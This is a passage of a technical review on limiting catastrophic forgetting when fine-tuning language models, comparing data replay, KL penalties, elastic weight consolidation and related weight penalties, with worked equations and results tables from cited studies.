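A small p may raise a language model's loss on old text very little, although one theoretical result seems to suggest that p has to be large. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves and proves that supervised training ends with the old one holding exactly the share p of the model's probability. With 1% replay, the old behaviour would keep 1%. But a language model can usually identify the kind of text from its opening words, so the imbalance raises its loss only at the start. The increase is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, which comes to 0.0045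 nats per token over a 1,024-token sequence. Marek and colleagues removed even this increase from their measurements by starting every sequence with a marker for its corpus. Without the marker, the measured loss on old text would have risen even if the model had forgotten nothing.

### The 1% rule

Bethune and colleagues measured how much replay is enough. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 domains from a public collection called The Pile, including arXiv papers, emails and computer code. Each domain supplied between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and p was 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. They evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the new domain. Forgetting was the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, which fitted this law:

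$$L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}} = L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{b}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and N the number of parameters, both as raw counts. The other constants depend on the domain. Forgetting grows with D because a larger dataset takes longer to learn, and it shrinks as N grows. Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

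For arXiv papers, the fitted constants are A = 1523, B = 544, a = 0.74, b = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Take a model of 334 million parameters and 3 million fine-tuning tokens. Without replay, the middle term is

$$\frac{1523 \times (3{,}000{,}000)^{0.30}}{(334{,}000{,}000)^{0.74}} \approx \frac{1523 \times 87.7}{2{,}030{,}000} \approx 0.066 \text{ nats per token}$$

With p = 1%, 1 + Bp is 6.44, so the model forgets as if it had 2.15 billion parameters. The denominator grows by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or 3.97, and the term falls to 0.017. The same calculation for two other domains gives:

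| Domain | Middle term, no replay | Middle term, 1% replay | Total rise, no replay | Total rise, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.196 | 0.065 |
| Wikipedia | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.066 |

Replay helps most with the mathematics exercises, which look least like web text. Bethune and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that 1% replay is enough to mitigate forgetting, and in places they write that it prevents it. For arXiv papers, though, the total rise falls by only about 40%, because replay does not remove the constant E. They attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher, constant rate undoes some of the final gains even if all the text comes from pretraining. More replay cannot fix that, though a gentler learning-rate schedule might.

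The law's average error is 0.49% of the whole pretraining loss. If that loss is about 3 nats, a plausible figure for models of this size, the error is 0.015 nats, nearly as large as the middle term for arXiv papers at 1% replay. The law is therefore good evidence that a little replay removes severe forgetting, but weaker evidence for choosing between 1% and 5% replay. It also extrapolates well, since a version fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens predicted the pretraining loss of larger models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

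The amount of pretraining text can be small. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its best checkpoint after training on about 600,000 pretraining tokens. Bethune and colleagues also tried limiting the pool of pretraining text to as few as 32,000 tokens. That was enough for short runs, but in long ones the model trained on the same passages many times, overfitted to them and forgot more of everything else.

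The rule may not hold for models with little spare capacity. Bethune and colleagues pretrained on about 100 tokens per parameter, but Marek and colleagues note that developers of small models meant to be cheap to run use up to 60,000. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two 6-million-parameter models on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by losing English. Changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost for how much Spanish it gained. Both models are tiny, so the point at which a large model runs out of spare capacity is still unknown.

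### What an average loss can hide

Average pretraining loss, like an average over benchmarks, can hide a collapse on a small part of the data. Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to a figure cited in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026). If fine-tuning raised a model's loss on Basque by 3 nats per token, enough to ruin its Basque, its average loss on Common Crawl would rise by only 0.001 nats per token.

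Random replay, like the measurement, includes very little text in rare languages. If 600,000 replayed tokens had the makeup of Common Crawl, about 210 of them would be Basque. A developer who needs the model to keep its Basque has to add Basque text deliberately and test Basque separately, for instance by making it one of the benchmarks on the worst-k curve.

Average loss is also insensitive to a few important tokens in a long text. In a worked arithmetic problem, most tokens are ordinary words and only a handful carry the answer. If a model predicts the words as well as before but gets the answer wrong, its loss will rise slightly and its accuracy will drop sharply.

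### Replay that improves the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the new task itself, although developers normally expect an anchor to reduce learning. They pretrained models of 150 million parameters on general web text and gave them 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. They fixed total training at 4 billion tokens, so any replay in the second stage shortened the first.

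They report the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data a model trained without replay would need to reach the same loss. They tested replay in ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, and in mid-training, which introduces the target data near the end of a single schedule. The last column shows the best result when they also moved some target data into the first stage.

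| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training, some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Mathematics | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The baseline for the last two columns is mid-training with no replay and all the target data at the end. Replay worked as well as early exposure for code, but for instruction following it achieved less than half of the possible gain on a logarithmic scale. Replay therefore cannot fully replace seeing the target domain during pretraining, though it is the only option for a developer who starts from someone else's finished model.

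Replay stops helping when the model has already seen much of the target data. When three quarters of the code data was moved into the first stage, replay made no useful difference and sometimes raised the loss. Too much replay also hurts, and the limit was lower for code than for the other two domains. These experiments used replay fractions between 25% and 87.5%, far above the 1% that Bethune and colleagues recommend for limiting forgetting. They also found that a little replay lowered the loss on the new domain, mainly in small models, but the effect was so small that they left the replay fraction, p, out of their law for that loss.

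Kotha and Liang then tested two fine-tuning tasks on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On recorded demonstrations of people using websites, accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data improved it by up to 4.5%. This worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web-browsing dataset. Accuracy was scored offline against the recorded actions, so it does not directly measure success on live websites. For the other task, they trained on 200 million tokens of Basque with general web text as replay, which improved accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%. The test, a translation of COPA, has only 500 questions, so a gain of this size is about one standard error. The gain is more believable because a wide range of replay fractions helped and it also appeared with 40 million tokens.

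Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons replay might help. It may soften the jump in loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting to a small dataset. They illustrate overfitting with a 400-dimensional linear regression, in which the model learns weights from plentiful data and then adjusts them using a few noisy examples. With fewer than 400 new examples, fitting without replay did worse than random guessing, and replay removed much of the added error.

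In the same toy problem, a penalty on the size of the adjustment worked much better than replay. Kotha and Liang treated weight decay as the natural equivalent for language models and found that it barely helped. But weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, as the toy penalty does. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, covered in the next section, would be a closer equivalent.

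### Replay inside reinforcement learning

The best-known early use of replay in language-model reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers and then trained it against a reward model with an algorithm called PPO. The model became much better at following instructions, but its scores on several public language benchmarks fell, a cost they call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added pretraining text to the objective and called the result PPO-ptx:

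$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" mixes pretraining data into reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. The pretraining loss is weighted by a coefficient γ, set to 27.8. Training also includes a KL penalty, whose reference is the model fine-tuned on example answers.

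PPO-ptx reduced the performance drops on every benchmark and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Human raters liked its answers about as much as those of the version without replay. PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

Ouyang and colleagues compared mixing in pretraining data with raising the KL coefficient, β. A suitable weight γ on the pretraining data reversed the declines on DROP and SQuADv2 with little drop in reward, whereas a larger β reduced reward a lot and never fully recovered either score. Changing the KL reference to the original GPT-3 gave similar results, so the reference was probably not the problem. More likely, the KL penalty fell short because it applied only to answers to customers' prompts, while replay also applied to web text, which those prompts did not cover.

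The extra term in PPO-ptx changes which policy is optimal, but replay in reinforcement learning does not always do this. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* considers training that minimises reverse KL to a fixed target, with old samples reweighted to account for the distribution they were drawn from. In this setting, replay leaves the optimum unchanged and only ensures that small batches contain some of the old behaviour.

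Replay can also use correct answers from earlier in the same run, as in the PantryPlan and MathIR tests. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO without a KL penalty, stored such answers and kept training on them with a weight of 0.1. For each test problem, they measured how far the model's final success rate fell below the best rate it had reached. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, replay cut the average drop from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct rose from 68.8% to 75.5%. But replay slowed some learning, since the best rates reached were about six points lower on average.

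Shen and colleagues also showed that data order alone can cause forgetting. They ran supervised fine-tuning on successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run, once in their original order and once shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding, the average gap was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. This supports spreading old examples throughout training instead of keeping old and new examples in separate blocks.

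In a comparison between replaying stored successes and applying a reverse-KL penalty, the model trained with the penalty forgot more on mathematics but kept most of the variety in its coding solutions. The paper attributes this difference to the base model, which could already solve most of the coding problems within 64 attempts. A KL penalty can protect only what the reference model could do, while replay also protects what the model has learned since. All these tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so they do not show whether replaying successes would preserve other languages or refusals.

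### When the original data are missing

Most companies that release model weights keep the pretraining data private. Developers without access to it can use public text or text generated by the model instead. Marek and colleagues compared the two while teaching Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For the public text, they used the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model. To generate text with Llama, they prompted it with only the marker that opens a document. Although the model had been instruction-tuned, it produced text much like pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code.

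Marek and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. A forward-KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token training required the model to learn a new distribution in addition to the Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on the OLMo data to stay the same.

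The choice of loss therefore matters more with substitute data than with the original pretraining data. In an earlier experiment with a 205-million-parameter model whose pretraining data was available, next-token replay was only slightly worse than the KL penalty, and generated text worked about as well as the original data under the KL penalty. The remaining gap between the two losses probably comes from sampling noise, which a KL over the whole vocabulary avoids. However, the KL penalty needs the reference model's probabilities, so it loses some of replay's computational savings.

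Kotha and Liang used stand-ins with next-token training and saw gains in both of their tests with 8-billion-parameter models. The results do not contradict each other, because those gains were on the new task. The same stand-in could help a model learn Basque and still weaken another ability.

Generated text seldom contains rare knowledge because the model mostly produces high-probability text. A sample of 600,000 tokens, for example, would probably contain little or no Basque. Generating more text adds such material slowly, so it is usually easier to choose prompts that call for it or to apply the KL penalty to public text that contains it.

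### Rehearsing what post-training taught

Raw pretraining text does little to protect behaviour that a model learned in post-training. Whether a model refuses a request, for example, depends on the probabilities it assigns to possible replies in a chat format. Web pages rarely contain such chats, so a model that refuses dangerous requests and one that complies can have the same loss on web pages. Yet Padmanabhan and colleagues found that abilities learned in post-training were the most at risk. The three tests in the Verilog experiment measure knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether these abilities had been damaged.

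The replay data should therefore resemble the data from the training stage whose effects the developer wants to keep. Kotha and Liang, for example, replayed instruction-following conversations to an instruction-tuned model, and web text when they continued pretraining in Basque. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller version of this approach for a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. The developers mixed their new examples with part of that data, chosen to reinforce instruction following, along with extended reasoning traces and answers generated by the unmodified model.

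If the post-training data is private, the developer can collect prompts, have the reference model answer them before training begins, and replay the answers. As Marek and colleagues point out, instruction tuning usually leaves the user's side of the conversation out of the loss, so the model may be unable to write realistic requests, and the developer has to get the prompts elsewhere. Replay protects refusals only if those prompts include requests the model should refuse. Later sections cover how to choose such prompts, how well interleaved safety examples work, and how diluting harmful data with ordinary conversations can hide bad behaviour without removing it.

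## Penalising changes to the weights

Replay and KL penalties both require the model to process extra text alongside the new data, and suitable text can be hard to collect. EWC needs old data only once, before training, to estimate how much each weight matters, and it doesn't need to run a second model during training. This estimate is hard to get right because it has to summarize everything the model should keep doing with one number per weight.

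### Two derivations of elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC from Bayes' rule. Let $D_A$ be the old data and $D_B$ the new. If the two are independent given the weights, then

$$-\ln p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = -\ln p(D_B \mid \theta) - \ln p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the new data, summed over examples. The old data enters only through the second term, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. If the old training ended at a peak of this distribution, the slope there is zero and the leading term is quadratic:

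$$-\ln p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \frac{N_A}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight i, averaged over them:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

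Dividing everything by the number of new examples, $N_B$, turns the summed loss into an average and gives the EWC loss from the first section, with $\lambda = N_A / N_B$. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens and trained further on 100 million, λ would be 10,000. In practice, developers tune λ because pretraining rarely stops at an exact peak and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

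The second derivation starts from the KL divergence on old inputs. Write δ for the change in the weights. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero too. Its second derivatives are the entries of the full Fisher matrix, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_{\text{ref}} + \delta}) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

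Keeping only the terms with i = j leaves a sum of half of each squared weight change times that weight's Fisher information. Reverse KL has the same expansion. For small weight changes, EWC therefore approximates a KL penalty on the old inputs, with β equal to λ, without running those inputs again.

The second argument is the more useful one for language models, because it holds at any reference checkpoint, including one whose training stopped early.

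### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher information 1 and 0.01 on the old data, so the old task is much more sensitive to changes in the first. If the weights change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the loss on the new task is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 2)^2$. Minimising it requires a total change of 2, which either weight could provide alone.

The simplest penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2$, treats all weights alike. Researchers often call it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The table compares it with EWC, using the quadratic approximation for the KL.

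| Penalty | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | New-task loss | KL on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.505 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| L2-SP, λ = 8.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.019 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |

In the last two rows, L2-SP and EWC disturb the old task equally. L2-SP limits the disturbance by blocking most of the new learning, whereas EWC shifts the learning to the weight that barely affects the old task. EWC also moves that weight nearly twice as far as unpenalised training does, so its advantage depends on the importance estimate still being right at that distance.

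### Other estimates of importance

Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses use the same kind of penalty as EWC but estimate importance differently. Synaptic intelligence does it during the original training. At every step it multiplies each weight's change by the negative of its gradient, which approximates how much that change lowered the loss. It adds these up and divides by the square of the weight's total movement:

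$$\Omega_i = \frac{-\sum_t g_i(t)\,\big(\theta_i(t+1) - \theta_i(t)\big)}{(\theta_{\text{end},i} - \theta_{\text{start},i})^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the gradient at step t and ε prevents division by zero. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$ that travels from d to 0, the loss falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, so the importance comes out as h/2. Charging $\Omega\,\delta^2$ then reproduces the old loss exactly. The method needs a record of the whole training run, so it is no use to a developer who has only the finished checkpoint.

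Memory aware synapses measures how sensitive the size of the network's output is to each weight:

$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

For a classifier or language model, f(x) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The method needs no correct answers and works on any inputs. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) point out that it protects scores that have no effect on behaviour. An answer with a very large negative score has almost no probability, but its weights receive high importance because the score's magnitude is large. The measure can also change when behaviour does not, because adding the same number to every logit changes their size without changing any probability.

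### Setting up EWC for a language model

The developer's choice of data for the Fisher estimate determines which weights the penalty protects. An estimate made on exam questions, for example, does not protect a weight that matters only for refusals. If the original data is missing, the developer can use the reference model's own answers instead, as in replay. Fisher information is defined using outputs sampled from the reference model, so generated answers are the right ones to use, and only the prompts substitute for the original data.

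The next step is to compute the gradient of the log-probability for each example separately, square it and average the squares. A common shortcut is to square the average gradient of a batch instead. Gradients from different examples largely cancel near the end of training, so with 32 examples per batch this estimate can be about 32 times too small. Many implementations also use answers from a dataset instead of sampling them from the model. This gives the "empirical Fisher", which can be far smaller than the estimate from sampled answers when the model is confident.

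The developer stores two extra numbers per weight, the reference value and the Fisher estimate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reference weights take about 14 GB in a 16-bit format, and the Fisher values take about 28 GB in a 32-bit format, which handles very small numbers better. During training, the penalty adds $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})$ to each weight's gradient.

Finally, λ has to be set by trial, on a logarithmic scale, because the size of the Fisher values varies with the model, the data and the way the code averages over tokens. A λ from another project is therefore a poor starting point. A developer should plot a learning-forgetting frontier from several values and include some runs with a lower learning rate and no penalty. (Over several rounds of training the penalties can accumulate, which a later section covers.)

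### Ignored interactions between weights

The full Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which for a billion weights means $10^{18}$ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. Suppose an output depends on the sum of two weights, and every entry of their Fisher matrix is 1. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the output stays the same and the KL is zero. If both rise by 1, the quadratic KL is 2. The diagonal penalty is 1 in both cases. If a thousand such weights all rise by 1, the diagonal penalty is a thousand times smaller than the quadratic KL.

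Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured how much the diagonal leaves out, using a network small enough for the full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. The network was a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, trained on handwritten digits. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1.0 at every noise level, meaning that the omitted part was about as large as the whole matrix. One direction in weight space dominated, with a curvature usually ten to a hundred times that of the next. Penalising movement along that direction requires about the same resources as a diagonal penalty and, combined with replay, more than halved forgetting on a long series of ImageNet classes.

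The theory behind this fix relies on how diffusion models behave when their input is mostly noise, so there is little reason to expect one direction to be enough for a language model. The error figure also somewhat overstates the practical problem, because a large matrix has far more entries off the diagonal than on it, and the off-diagonal entries matter only to the extent that training moves the weights in the directions they describe.

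### A quadratic that holds only near the start

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a closely related quadratic on a language model. They expanded the pretraining loss itself, using its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

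This version keeps the interactions between weights, so any error comes from treating the loss as quadratic. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter OLMo models on code and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual one. The prediction was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and increasingly too high at larger ones. It was also worse for models pretrained on more tokens, which is discouraging because developers now pretrain small models for very long. (The next section covers a measurement of how long EWC's own approximation lasts during training.)

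The quadratic can be wrong in the other direction for a single confident behaviour. If one weight sets the log-odds of refusing a certain request, its Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's refusal rate. The table compares the quadratic with the exact divergences for the refusal example in the first section.

| Change in refusal rate | Quadratic estimate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
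|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 99% | 2.64 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% to 50% | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The weight changes by the same amount in both rows, but EWC's penalty is 25 times as large when an undecided model learns to refuse as when a model that reliably refuses becomes undecided. Anyone using EWC to keep an aligned model's refusals needs the larger penalty to fall on the second change.

### Underestimated importance where the model is confident

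Liu and Chang trace much of EWC's poor record to the same cause. In a network's last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of answer k is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The importance of that answer's weights is therefore

$$F_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k - y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

When the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, every $p_k - y_k$ is near zero, and so is the importance of every weight. Developers compute the importances at the end of training, when the model's confidence on the training data is highest.

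Their formula is the empirical Fisher, which makes the problem worse. If the model refuses with probability 0.99 and the data records a refusal, the empirical value is 0.01², or 0.0001. The true Fisher information averages over the model's own answers, including the rare compliant one, and is 0.0099, about a hundred times larger. Sampling answers from the model would recover the true value, but it takes many samples to catch an answer that appears once in a hundred. The empirical estimate does harm because it is uneven, with examples where the model is uncertain dominating and well-learned ones hardly counting. If the values were uniformly small, a larger λ would make up for them.

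Liu and Chang address this by reversing the sign of every logit before computing the importance. The softmax then gives the correct answer almost no probability, so $(y_k - \tilde p_k)^2$ is close to 1 for that answer. In one test, an image classifier learned 50 classes from ImageNet and then five more at a time until it had learned 100. Ordinary EWC then classified 5.8% of images correctly, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last five classes. Memory aware synapses reached 13.7%, and the reversed version of EWC reached 58.9%.

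They also trained a model that answers questions about images on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the second task, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, began at 73%. After the fourth task, it had fallen to 52% with ordinary EWC and 67% with the reversed version. Both versions learned the last task equally well.

Neither test used a model that generates text. The method might behave differently with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because the same formula would give nearly as much importance to a wrong token whose score is far below all the others as to the correct token.

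### EWC on language models

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used EWC while teaching Lithuanian to the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained all the weights on a tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a collection of web text. They had no access to Gemma's pretraining data, so they computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English. They tried λ = 0 and five values from 100 to $10^{12}$.

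Without the penalty, average English accuracy on seven benchmarks fell sharply, and accuracy on the Lithuanian versions often ended lower than it started. With EWC, the model kept its English scores on all seven and improved in Lithuanian on all but a reading-comprehension test and a truthfulness test. The model lost much of its mathematical ability without the penalty, since the new text contained little mathematics, but kept it when λ was above a million. At the strongest setting, the model behaved much like the original, and its Lithuanian became less fluent as λ rose past a billion.

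The results suggest that a Fisher estimate from a small English exam set can protect other abilities, including school mathematics. It is harder to judge how much of this is due to EWC, because every run used the same learning rate, 0.0002, and the run without a penalty got worse even on Lithuanian tests, which may mean that the rate was too high. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a lower learning rate could match a more elaborate method. Šliogeris and colleagues note that they compared EWC with no other method and that their use of MMLU for the Fisher estimate lacks a theoretical justification. They also did not test refusals.

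Watts and colleagues used EWC in a study mainly about sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a way of pretraining that lowers the loss at the worst point within a small distance of the current weights. This favours flat regions, where later changes to the weights do less damage. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pretrained ordinarily, at the same loss on code. When they added EWC during fine-tuning, models pretrained with SAM still had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

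Both sides of that comparison used EWC, so it measures the value of SAM more than that of EWC. The result does fit the quadratic formula, in which forgetting depends on how far the weights move and how steeply the loss curves in that direction. SAM reduces the curvature in advance and EWC restrains the movement, so using both can help more than using either alone.

### Output and weight penalties on the same facts

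In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of penalty. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts such as which country a place is in, including 8,000 it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other facts that it had recalled reliably before the training, and counted each wrong answer as a hallucination caused by the training.

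Their output penalty, which they call self-distillation, is a forward KL towards a frozen copy of the model. They made the copy after one round of training on known facts, so it had learned the question format but no new facts. They computed the KL on the same examples used for fine-tuning. Accuracy on the old facts peaked at about 93% early in training and ended as follows:

| Method | Old facts correct | New facts correct |
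|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Squared distance from a frozen copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| KL penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on the old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The KL penalty may have had a drawback that this table does not show, because accuracy counts only the top answer. A model can score 100% while still giving the old answer considerable probability.

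Kaplan and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of memory. The network represents each subject as a vector k, called its key, and scores an answer y as $u_y^\top W k$, where W is a matrix that stores the facts and $u_y$ is the output vector for that answer. Learning that subject j has answer a, with a small learning rate η, adds approximately $\eta(u_a - \bar u)k_j^\top$ to W, where $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. For an old subject h, the score of answer y then shifts by

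$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for where Milan is also shifts towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys.

They tested this by teaching the model up to a million invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names recombined pieces of real ones, but by at most 4 points when the names were random identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases. With 10,000 places and four levels of resemblance to real names, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order as the overlap measured before training. A shortage of capacity alone would not produce this pattern.

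In this account, a squared-distance penalty fails because the size of the update does not depend on $k_h$, so the penalty is the same for learning about Bergadena as for learning about a random identifier. A KL penalty acts on the output scores, where the interference appears. Limiting the KL to the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen copy worked almost as well as using the whole vocabulary, while limiting it to 76 random tokens did not help.

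The explanation fits squared distance better than EWC, because EWC's importance values depend on the old subjects. In the same memory model, a full Fisher matrix would contain exactly the overlap that matters, but EWC keeps only the diagonal, which omits it. EWC's Fisher estimate also came from facts the model knew very well, where the empirical Fisher is smallest. EWC's low score may therefore reflect these two known defects rather than a general limit of weight penalties.

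The test also favoured the KL penalty because the old and new questions covered the same four relations in the same format, so staying close on one set helped with the other. The comparison gives little evidence about abilities far from the new data, such as translation.

Freezing some weights is the extreme form of a weight penalty, and it worked well when the developer did not want the model to learn new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, taught the model the question format and kept 93.1% of the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to one part of the attention layers, to protect the old facts as well.

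### Drift in the output embeddings

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that when the new text is in another language, much of the forgetting comes from the output embeddings of tokens that never appear in that text. A language model has an output embedding for each token, a vector that it compares with its internal state $h$ to score that token as the next one. If a token never appears in the new data, no example pulls its embedding toward $h$, and every training step pushes it away with a gradient of $p_t h$, where $p_t$ is the small probability that the model gives the token.

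These gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, scales them up. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that gradient, $\sqrt{v}$, plus a small constant ε:

$$\text{step} \approx \text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here m is the average gradient. If the gradient always points the same way, m and $\sqrt{v}$ are about equal in size, and the weight takes nearly a full step however small the gradient is. The default ε of $10^{-8}$ is too small to prevent this. Han and colleagues raised it to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only. This shrinks the update to a weight with a typical gradient of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ from 83% of a full step to 0.05%, while weights with large gradients are much less affected.

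They first located the source of the forgetting by freezing one group of weights at a time while training models on Korean. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without reducing new learning. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference. Raising ε then removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. That range excludes an eighth model, the smallest, which broke down at its best learning rate. New learning generally held up, though one 410-million-parameter model varied widely between runs.

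Han and colleagues compared this change with ordinary anchors on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ε on output embeddings | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Squared distance, λ = 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Squared distance, λ = 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 96.5% | −95.3% |

They left EWC out because they assumed no access to original data for the Fisher estimate.

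The KL penalty reduced new learning more than the other methods here, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that it caused almost no reduction. Han and colleagues argue that staying close to the original predictions on Korean text conflicts with the aim of learning Korean. This is true but cannot explain the whole loss. If the training loss and the penalty are both averaged per token and the penalty is a forward KL, the optimum at β = 0.1 is a mixture of the new data's distribution and the original predictions, with 91% of the weight on the new data. That should allow most of the learning. The penalty may have been much stronger than its coefficient suggests, for instance if the code summed it over tokens. Han and colleagues tried no smaller β, so their result does not rule out a useful KL penalty in this setting.

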